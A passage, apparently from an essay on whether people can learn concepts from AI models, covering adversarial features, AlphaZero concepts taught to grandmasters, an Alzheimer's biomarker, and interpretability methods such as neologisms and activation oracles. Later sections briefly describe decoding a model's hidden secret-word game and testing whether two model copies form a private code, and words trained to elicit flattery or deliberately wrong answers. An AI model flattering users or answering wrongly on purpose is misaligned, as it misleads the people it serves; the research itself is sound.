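If the patterns were important properties of the objects in the pictures, we might expect them to help networks that learn in other ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests this with four kinds of training. Supervised training, which Ilyas and colleagues used, teaches a network to predict labels. In the other three, the network gets no labels and learns to match different versions of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. A linear probe then predicts the class from what the network has learned.

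They made new images rather than using the relabelled ones. They altered each image until its activations in the last layers of a supervised network nearly matched those of an image of another object. Using an ordinary network gave them a set of images with non-robust features, and using a robust network gave them a set with robust features. They then trained on each set and divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy after training on ordinary images.

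On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79 percent of the ordinary accuracy in all four kinds of training, while non-robust features kept as little as 31 percent. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, non-robust features kept 64.5 percent under supervised training but 14.1 percent when the network learned to remove noise. Robust features kept 88 and 86 percent in the same two cases. Patterns taken from networks trained without labels also worked best with the kind of training that produced them.

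Attacks also transferred poorly between tasks. One classifier, built on a network trained to match pictures, classified about 79 percent of images correctly. An attack on the matching task reduced its accuracy only to 70 percent, while an attack on the classification task reduced it to less than 1 percent. A simplified attack on the matching task transferred better, reducing accuracy to 33 percent.

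Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, like a hidden mark added to every picture of a frog. Their results make it less likely that supervised networks have found something deep about frogs that people missed. But their definition of a real feature is demanding, since it requires the feature to help in every kind of training. A pattern may predict labels on new photographs, as these do, and still be useless for filling in missing patches of an image.

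### Superposition as a rival explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition is the cause. The interference between overlapping features is normally small, but an attacker can make interference from many features add up. Suppose 400 features each overlap with the "frog" feature by 0.05. Raising all of them by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1, to "frog", as much as if a frog were in the picture. Each of the 400 features could be a familiar concept, but the change would look like noise because they have nothing in common except their overlap with "frog".

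Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition increased, but they hesitated to apply this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis confirmed the finding with a stronger attack on toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They also showed that adversarial training reduces superposition in these networks.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in the image classifier ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of it with different degrees of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Attacked images activated more dictionary entries than ordinary images did, an average of 351 compared with 126 in the last stage. Both results fit their explanation that superposition makes classifiers vulnerable to attack, but reconstruction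 error depends on more than superposition, and they could not change superposition in a real network to test its effect on robustness.

To explain the relabelling experiment, they suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful mechanisms, from which a new network can learn. They did not test this. This explanation would also require separately trained networks to overlap their features in similar ways, since a new network could not learn about frogs from overlaps peculiar to the original one.

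Work from 2026 has brought the two explanations closer together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. In artificial data where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those. The ResNet18 results also fit this account, in which the fragile patterns are real features of the data. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that the formula for the attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. A method for changing superposition in real networks could help settle the disagreement, so for now it is an evidence limit.

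### What people make of adversarial images

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. In the first experiment, participants chose between the machine's label and one drawn at random from the labels of the other images, and they rejected the machine's label for only 3 of the 48 images. But many of the images in this research were visible patterns that machines confidently label as objects, rather than photographs with changes too small to notice. People's success with them is therefore little evidence that people can recognize the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

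The result also depended on the task. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the small choice of labels. Someone choosing between "school bus" and "penguin" for a yellow and black pattern doesn't need to see a bus in it. Five further experiments varied the images, the labels and the method of attack. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

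Subtle changes to real photographs provide a more relevant test. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people chose, for example, which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat when neither showed one. The alterations that steer networks also slightly biased people's choices in the same direction. Detecting such a small bias takes many choices. If people picked the picture altered toward "cat" 52 percent of the time instead of 50, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 2,500 choices.

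So human vision responds to some of the patterns the networks use, even when people don't notice them. But a faint bias in forced choices doesn't show that people could use these patterns to classify pictures.

### Unseen, unnamed or inconceivable

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may fail to recognise the patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because their minds cannot grasp detail spread over a whole image. The word "incomprehensible" covers both problems, as well as the milder one of having no name for a pattern.

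Failing to perceive a pattern is a limit that better evidence can remove, because an instrument can make the pattern visible. People can't see the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to nectar, but a suitable camera reveals them, and anyone can then understand what they are for. The experiments on relabelled images clearly involve this kind of limit, since a person looking at a picture of a dog can't be expected to notice shifts in pixel values of 2 steps in 255.

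People also seem to have no names for these patterns. When Li and colleagues generated images from non-robust features alone, starting from random noise, the results still looked like noise. This limit lies in human concepts, but people might be able to overcome it with training. A spectrogram, which shows the frequencies in a recording, looks like smudges to most people, yet some phoneticians have learned to read words from one.

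This evidence doesn't show that people are unable to conceive the patterns. Ilyas and colleagues showed that the new classifiers could learn them, but didn't try to teach them to anyone, and the studies of human vision measured first impressions. For a fairer test, researchers could amplify the changes until they are easy to see, let people practise for many hours with feedback, and then ask them to sort changes they haven't seen before. Nakkiran's alterations, which carry no useful pattern, could serve as a control. If people learned to sort the ordinary alterations but not Nakkiran's, that would show they can learn the patterns, even without names for them. If they failed at both, the display might be unsuitable, the practice might be too short, or the pattern might be a sum of thousands of faint clues that nobody could add up by eye.

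## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

Researchers at Google DeepMind extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any person, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The work on adversarial images lacks a teaching experiment like this.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice from chess players. Any human concept inside it must therefore have come from the game itself. It is also strong enough to have learned things that people don't know. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World* recounts its 2017 match victory over Stockfish, one of the most powerful conventional chess programs. Because people have recorded their chess games and ideas for centuries, researchers can compare what AlphaZero learned with what people know.

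AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The search then explores possible continuations, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search selects and the results of the games.

### Familiar concepts in a self-taught network

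McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues pointed out in the 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that if the representations in strong networks bore no resemblance to human concepts, people could understand faithful explanations of the networks' decisions only to a limited extent. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues (2022) tested for such a resemblance. They wrote programs that calculate 116 chess concepts for any position, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and added the quantities Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. They then used linear probes to try to predict all these values from AlphaZero's activations.

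Many of the probes succeeded on the trained network but did poorly on the untrained one, so their success depended on what the network had learned. For many concepts, accuracy began to rise rapidly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Within the trained network, accuracy rose through roughly the first ten of 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. The later blocks may select moves or compute features that weren't on the list.

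Late in training, Stockfish's measures of threats and of material, the total value of the pieces, became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero may have begun using its own concepts instead, but a mismatch can also have a more ordinary cause. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, Black's queen could be captured. The network had probably looked a move ahead, while Stockfish's score still included the queen.

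Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but the figure fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. They call the deeper representations alien. However, accuracy would also fall if those layers discarded information they no longer needed for choosing a move, so researchers can show that a network has a concept people lack only by finding the concept itself.

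### Comparing the chosen plan with rejected ones

Chess players had already found patterns in AlphaZero's games by hand, notably in the book *Game Changer*, but people searching this way tend to find what they already know how to recognise. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a search that needs no human labels. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

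"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. Its method assumes that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and is designed to find concepts that motivate a plan lasting several moves.

In any position, AlphaZero's search prefers one sequence of moves and rejects others. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, the concept should be more present along that plan than along a rejected one. Let *z⁺* be the network's activations at one step of the chosen plan and *z⁻* those at the same step of a rejected plan. The method looks for a list of weights *v* that satisfies:

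*v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step*

Of the lists that do so, it selects the one with the smallest total size, |*v₁*| + |*v₂*| + …, which tends to set most weights to zero.

Suppose there are only two activations. After the first move they are (2, 3) in the chosen plan and (1, 3) in the rejected one, and after the second they are (4, 3) and (2, 5). The chosen plan must score at least 1 higher after each move, which rules out weights of all zeros. The weights (1, −1) give leads of 1 and 4, and the weights (1, 0) give leads of 1 and 2, so both qualify. The method selects (1, 0) because its total size is 1 instead of 2, so the concept doesn't depend on the second activation.

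For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the method reverses the inequality. It excludes pairs of plans that AlphaZero rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. It also adds rejected plans that branch off later in the sequence, so fewer directions fit by coincidence.

Schut and colleagues applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale for playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent against the other. Their different choices in these positions probably reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training.

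### What the filters keep and what they remove

The search produced many directions, including some that represented known concepts and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them first for teachability and then for novelty.

The teachability filter used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are positions where the chosen plan scores higher at every step along the concept's direction than a rejected plan. As the student, they chose the most recent version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20 percent of the best moves in these positions. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on others.

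As a control, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the reported examples, students learned a concept faster from its own prototypes than from random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Training on prototypes also improved the student's play in random positions more than training on random positions did, so the student learned something general as well.

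This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The novelty filter then compared the positions in AlphaZero's games with those in games between grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. They then tried to rebuild each concept from a fixed number of directions taken from one set of games or the other:

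*novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games*

A concept passed if this difference was positive for every number of directions tested. The filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, leaving less than 2 percent of the original ones.

"Novel" here means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. Grandmasters might still know such a concept but seldom reach positions where they can use it, or avoid it because a simpler plan works against human opponents. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero trains to play optimally, whereas people can exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time.

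The teachability filter is a more serious problem for studying the limits of human concepts. If AlphaZero has concepts that nobody could learn from a few examples, a student network would probably have struggled with many of them too, and the filter would have removed them before any grandmaster saw them. We can't tell how many of the discarded candidates were like this, since many were probably just familiar or useless. The filter made sense for a study that aimed to show that teaching is possible, but it means we can't use the results to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

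The student network may also have found some concepts easy that people would find very hard, because it was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same design. Researchers could test this by trying to teach people concepts that the student learned quickly, slowly and not at all, and checking whether people's success falls in the same order.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in all. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

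The players weren't told which puzzles belonged together or given a description of any concept, so they had to notice for themselves what the examples had in common. The puzzles were assigned to tests at random.

| Grandmaster | First test | Retest | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

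Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, a rise from 25 to 47 percent. (Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which is what a retest score of 7 out of 16 would give.) Scores rose for eight of the concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

### A bishop that takes two moves to reach its square

In one opening puzzle, the grandmaster placed White's bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further, to g5, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. Both sides have spent one extra move, and the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

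That pawn's position determines whether a later sacrifice works. Black castles, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White's queen recaptures there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which allows a black bishop to take the queen. White captures the knight, lets the bishop take the queen, and then captures the bishop. By the usual values, White has given up 9 points for 6. White is still better because Black's king is exposed with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

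Provoking a pawn advance and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but preparing a long-term queen sacrifice with a small bishop move several moves earlier is surprising. In another puzzle from the same concept, White quietly moves the queen to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn by advancing it from in front of its own king. A grandmaster called that pawn advance "not natural".

The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in the first test and two of the four in the retest. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of a piece. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They also fitted a graph relating AlphaZero's concepts to labelled ones, which linked this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links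 relate the concept to familiar ideas, but they don't define it well enough for a chess coach to find new examples.

### Did the players learn the concepts?

With only four puzzles per concept in each test, luck has a large effect. Suppose a player can already solve four of a concept's eight puzzles, and the eight are split randomly between the tests. In 24 percent of cases, three or all four of the solvable puzzles will end up in the retest, and the player's score will rise by at least two without any learning. A fall of that size is equally likely, so luck doesn't favour the retest, but it makes the results for single concepts unreliable.

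Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But if each concept counts as one observation, the results are eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. Results that varied this much must have a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero. The evidence is weaker still if the sizes of the changes are ignored. Scores improved on eight of the ten concepts where they changed, and if gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more gains would occur about 5.5 percent of the time. The players' scores probably improved by more than luck would explain, but the evidence is modest, and Schut and colleagues themselves call the study a proof of concept.

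The lack of a control group makes it harder to say what caused the improvement. The players may have just got used to the kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues had selected positions where even a very strong version of AlphaZero preferred a move other than the solution, so the obvious move was often wrong. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might have learned to distrust their first idea. For example, if a player's first choice matched AlphaZero's move in 25 percent of these positions and their second choice in 45 percent, always switching to the second choice would produce almost all of the observed improvement, without any grasp of the individual concepts.

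Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming. They reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas, so such a hint would help them less than it would help weaker players. This is reasonable, but the first-test scores suggest that even these players missed most of the ideas.

Schut and colleagues also trained the student networks on random positions as a control. A similar control for people would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to positions unrelated to the concepts. Few players are good enough to take part, so each could instead serve as their own control, with a retest that included puzzles on a concept only another grandmaster had studied. Improving only on the concepts taught would show that the player had learned something specific to them, rather than a general lesson that helped equally with both kinds of puzzle.

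The retest should also include positions that resemble the prototypes but in which the natural move is best. Understanding a concept includes knowing when it doesn't apply. Every puzzle in the actual retest was an example of one of the concepts, so a player could score well without that knowledge.

Even a well-controlled gain might come from recognising good moves rather than understanding AlphaZero's reason for them. In the bishop puzzle, a player could learn that provoking a pawn is often useful and choose the right move without seeing the queen sacrifice. To test this, researchers could ask players for the rest of the plan and what change to the position would make it fail. Someone who understood the plan would say it fails if Black's pawn has not advanced to h6. The grandmasters did summarise their thinking in writing, and Schut and colleagues report that these summaries showed they understood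 AlphaZero's plans. The comments were generally appreciative, but a player who appreciates a plan after seeing it may still be unable to find the next one.

AlphaZero's greater calculating power complicates the comparison. A person may grasp the idea of a queen sacrifice but be unable to check whether it works in a particular position, because there are too many variations to follow. Failing for this reason would be a size limit. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why their plans fail. This would help separate players who lack the idea from those who have it but cannot check it.

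The results suggest that people can understand at least some of what is new in a superhuman program. Schut and colleagues found ideas that the best players missed, but the players described them afterwards in ordinary chess terms, so the ideas seem close to existing human knowledge. The researchers suggest that people's experience biases them towards certain concepts in certain positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, the grandmasters already had most of the necessary concepts and needed to learn new ways of combining them.

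### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

In medicine, the attempt to learn from a model began with a measurement instead of examples. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from DNA sequences and methylation, the small chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) describes its use in detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

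The diagnosis uses DNA fragments that circulate in the blood, many of them released by dying cells. Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades' representations of these fragments, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. Goodfire wanted to know what the classifier relied on. Probes showed that Pleiades accurately represents both the methylation and the length of a fragment. Researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each dictionary entry contributed to the diagnosis. Nine entries accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

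The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. When they plotted Pleiades' representations, they found that fragment length followed a U-shaped curve. Its curvature changed at certain lengths, including 167 base pairs, the length of DNA that wraps around one protein spool in the cell's nucleus plus a short connecting stretch. Several dictionary entries covered different parts of the range of fragment lengths, as with the rhymes in a language model.

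To check the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven statistics of fragment length for each of 354 genome regions, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeatedly resampled the training data and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 percent of the samples. They combined these in a simple classifier and tested it on 25 people from another study.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
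|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing, but it overlaps widely with the intervals for methylation and cell types. Testing the claim that fragment length generalises better therefore requires more than 25 people.

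Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. The signal might be specific to Alzheimer's, but a fault in how researchers collected the Alzheimer's samples could produce the same result. For example, if patients' blood had stood longer in the laboratory before processing than other people's, that alone might have made the fragments differ. The classifier's success with people from a separate study makes such a fault less likely, though both studies could share it. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect either the disease or an unrelated difference between the groups.

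On its website, Goodfire calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained for general use, but the result comes from 106 people. Unlike a new chess concept, fragment length was already familiar to researchers, and cancer researchers use it to look for early signs of disease. Pleiades gave researchers a reason to try it for Alzheimer's, which they had lacked. Goodfire presents the work as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first.

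For now, people have a usable measurement and a hypothesis. To explain the Alzheimer's signal, biologists would have to find out which cells release the unusual fragments, what cuts the DNA to those lengths, and whether the disease causes this. They already have the concepts to investigate each question, so they seem to lack only evidence. Validation in larger groups is under way, and GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that Prima Mente is running longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. If the fragments change before symptoms appear, the measurement could help with early diagnosis even while its cause remains unknown.

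Goodfire also reports that a model trained on genomes represents the evolutionary tree of life as a curved shape. Biologists had worked out much of that tree before such models existed, so they can check the shape against what they know. They had no comparable knowledge to check against for Alzheimer's, nor did the grandmasters for AlphaZero's plans.

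## New words for what models represent, and what resists being put into words

The grandmasters described AlphaZero's ideas in ordinary chess terms, but Schut and colleagues could only roughly define the concept behind the surprising bishop move. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect this difficulty to be common. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. They therefore treat interpretability as a problem of communication and propose coining new words, or neologisms, to convey human concepts to machines and machine concepts to people. One machine concept that may need a word is the idea behind AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say people have yet to understand the general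 idea behind it.

A useful word can't be too specific or too general. A word for one exact arrangement of chairs around a table would rarely be useful, and "thing" applies to everything, so it conveys very little. "Doomscroll" succeeded because it is informative and usable in many situations. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim compare a complete account of a network's circuits to the word for the chair arrangement, and tests that look only at a model's outputs to "thing". They want concepts more general than the first and more specific than the second.

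They also think new words would protect researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a single neuron, later known as the sentiment neuron, tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet identified.

### Are the existing words enough?

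Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will widen as machines overtake them. They are answering the objection that the gap will close by itself as models grow. They also expect people to remain unable to reason about adversarial examples, but the experiments on adversarial images didn't test what people could learn with practice.

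Other critics would prefer a complete map of a model's circuits, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that such maps can keep up with the growth of models. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but still don't understand the worm. It is also unclear how much detail is enough, since an explanation could go down to the atoms in the computer chip.

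The most important objection here is that people can describe any new idea with a longer combination of old words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede this, but reply that long descriptions get in the way of communication. Without the word "house", we would have to explain what we meant every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

This concession makes Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's claim more modest than their title. If a long description in familiar words exists, the obstacle is a size limit, and a new word helps by making the idea easier to handle. A concept limit would require something that no description in existing words conveys, and the argument about houses doesn't show that models contain such a thing. They also accept that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it. They think new words help most with concepts that a learner can't yet grasp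 alone but could grasp with guidance.

### How to teach a model a new word

To teach a model a new word, researchers add the word to the model's vocabulary, give it its own vector, and freeze everything else. They write requests that contain the new word and pair each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Training then adjusts the new vector until the model is more likely to give the chosen answers than the rejected ones. Prompts without the new word produce exactly the same output as before.

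Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on Google's Gemma. They replaced "ensure" with a new word in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". Gemma never met the length requirement when the test instructions used "ensure", but met it much more often when they used the new word.

Another new word stood for variety. For each request, the chosen answer was the latest in a series of different answers from a stronger model, and the rejected answer was the one before it. In the test, Gemma had to guess a number between 1 and 9. Random guessing has a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69 percent, chance of finding the number within ten guesses. Without the new word, Gemma usually answered 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 percent chance even with 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied and its chance of success much higher.

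Both words conveyed a human concept to the model. Only one experiment tried to convey a model's concept to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a word on the highest-scoring answers, using the lowest-scoring ones as the rejected answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" what the word meant, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not". Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" what the word meant, Gemma refused, which is consistent with the low scores it often gave refusals. But researchers could have learned about those low scores by reading them, so the experiment is weak evidence that new words can teach people something they could not otherwise find out.

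### Models describe their new words

A trained vector is a list of numbers, so people still need to find out what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model. They trained seven new words, each for a different effect on the model's answers, on a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The training examples contained no definitions, but Gemma could often describe the words in plain English. For the word that called for deliberately wrong answers, it wrote that such answers lacked complete or coherent content and were "like a digital shrug".

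A model can also make up a definition, so the researchers tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. They measured how far the answers moved from Gemma's usual behaviour towards the training examples:

*share of the gap closed = (result − usual result) / (training examples − usual result)*

They tested two types of description. For the longer type, Gemma answered a twelve-part questionnaire about the word, and a stronger model condensed the answers into an instruction. For the shorter type, Gemma listed synonyms.

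| Effect of the new word | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, except for the habit of saying "like". But a description can pass this test without being accurate. The description for wrong answers called for confused or unhelpful replies, incomplete sentences, and sometimes a random string of characters. Nonsense counts as wrong, so this description scored 127 percent, although "give an incorrect answer" would have described the concept better.

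Some of the synonyms would puzzle most people, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to a single sentence. The same word cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it more flattering.

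Part of the strangeness may come from the training. Each new vector started as a copy of an ordinary word's vector, and for both flattery and wrong answers that word was "single". This may be partly why Gemma's synonyms included "unique" for the flattery word and "tiny" for the wrong-answer word. The starting point doesn't explain the effect of "unrivaled", since that test used the ordinary English word. Machine-only synonyms are therefore a reason not to take a model's words at face value, but they aren't examples of concepts beyond human reach, because anyone can learn that "lack" makes these models brief.

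Another of their experiments came closer to a concept without a human name. They trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. With five examples in the prompt, Gemma produced such answers 28 percent of the time, and the new word raised this to 67 percent. People can use the word to get these answers without knowing what the answers have in common.

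### Translating activations into sentences

A model's description of a new word covers only how the word affects the model's answers. Other methods try to put the activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. In one demonstration, the model under study had learned a game in which it made users guess the word "tree" without saying the word itself. The oracle identified both the game and the secret word from that model's activations.

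Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. In one common dataset, a hidden instruction tells a model how to behave, and the oracle has to infer that behaviour from activations later in the conversation. Oracles also train on classification tasks and on predicting the text before or after an activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this training makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, so a correct answer may not demonstrate the ability being tested.

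The question itself can also prompt a guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10 percent. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

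Their main method requires neither questions nor known answers. As Anthropic explains, nobody can check directly whether a description of an activation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The method instead tests whether the description contains enough information to rebuild it. One copy of the model, the verbalizer *V*, turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor *R*, turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training reduces the error:

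*error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²*

The score is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. Both copies first learn from summaries of texts that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, and the score rises to 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the two copies would develop a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. This is reassuring because replacing "lack" with "shortage", for example, would probably lose any meaning that only the machine attached to "lack".

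The descriptions have also led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. In a separate test, they edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in Claude's activations. Claude then used the new rhyme about half the time.

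### When a wrong description still works

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about broad themes were true more often than specific details, and that statements were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Removing a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false statements hardly changed during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

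Researchers can check these statements against the text the model was reading, but they have no such check for statements about what the model itself represents. Unfamiliar concepts are a particular risk because the verbalizer learned to write from human text and another model's summaries. If an activation encodes something that has no word, the verbalizer will still produce fluent sentences about something familiar. Paraphrasing the description doesn't reveal the mistake, because the paraphrase repeats it.

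The reconstructor can also hide the mistake. It starts as a copy of the model's own layers, up to the one under study, so it may be able to compute the unfamiliar concept itself. In the earlier example of an observer who has never heard of prime numbers, the verbalizer might describe an activation as "a list of numbers: 7, 13, 31". The reconstructor's layers detect primes just as the original model's do, so it rebuilds the activation correctly from the list. The score is high even though the description never mentions that the numbers are prime. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the text is enough for another copy of the model, not that a person who reads it would understand what the activation represents.

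Existing tests don't show how often this happens. OpenAI's test of its automatic descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL was stricter in one respect, because GPT-4 had to predict the neurons' activity from the descriptions without sharing GPT-2 XL's weights. In a similar test for activations, people or an unrelated model would read the description and predict when the same pattern will occur in new texts.

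### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it can readily put into words. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to an activation would affect the words the model produces, now or later in the text. They average these effects over many positions in a thousand texts:

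*J = average of ∂(final-layer activation, here or later) / ∂(activation at this layer)*

*word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))*

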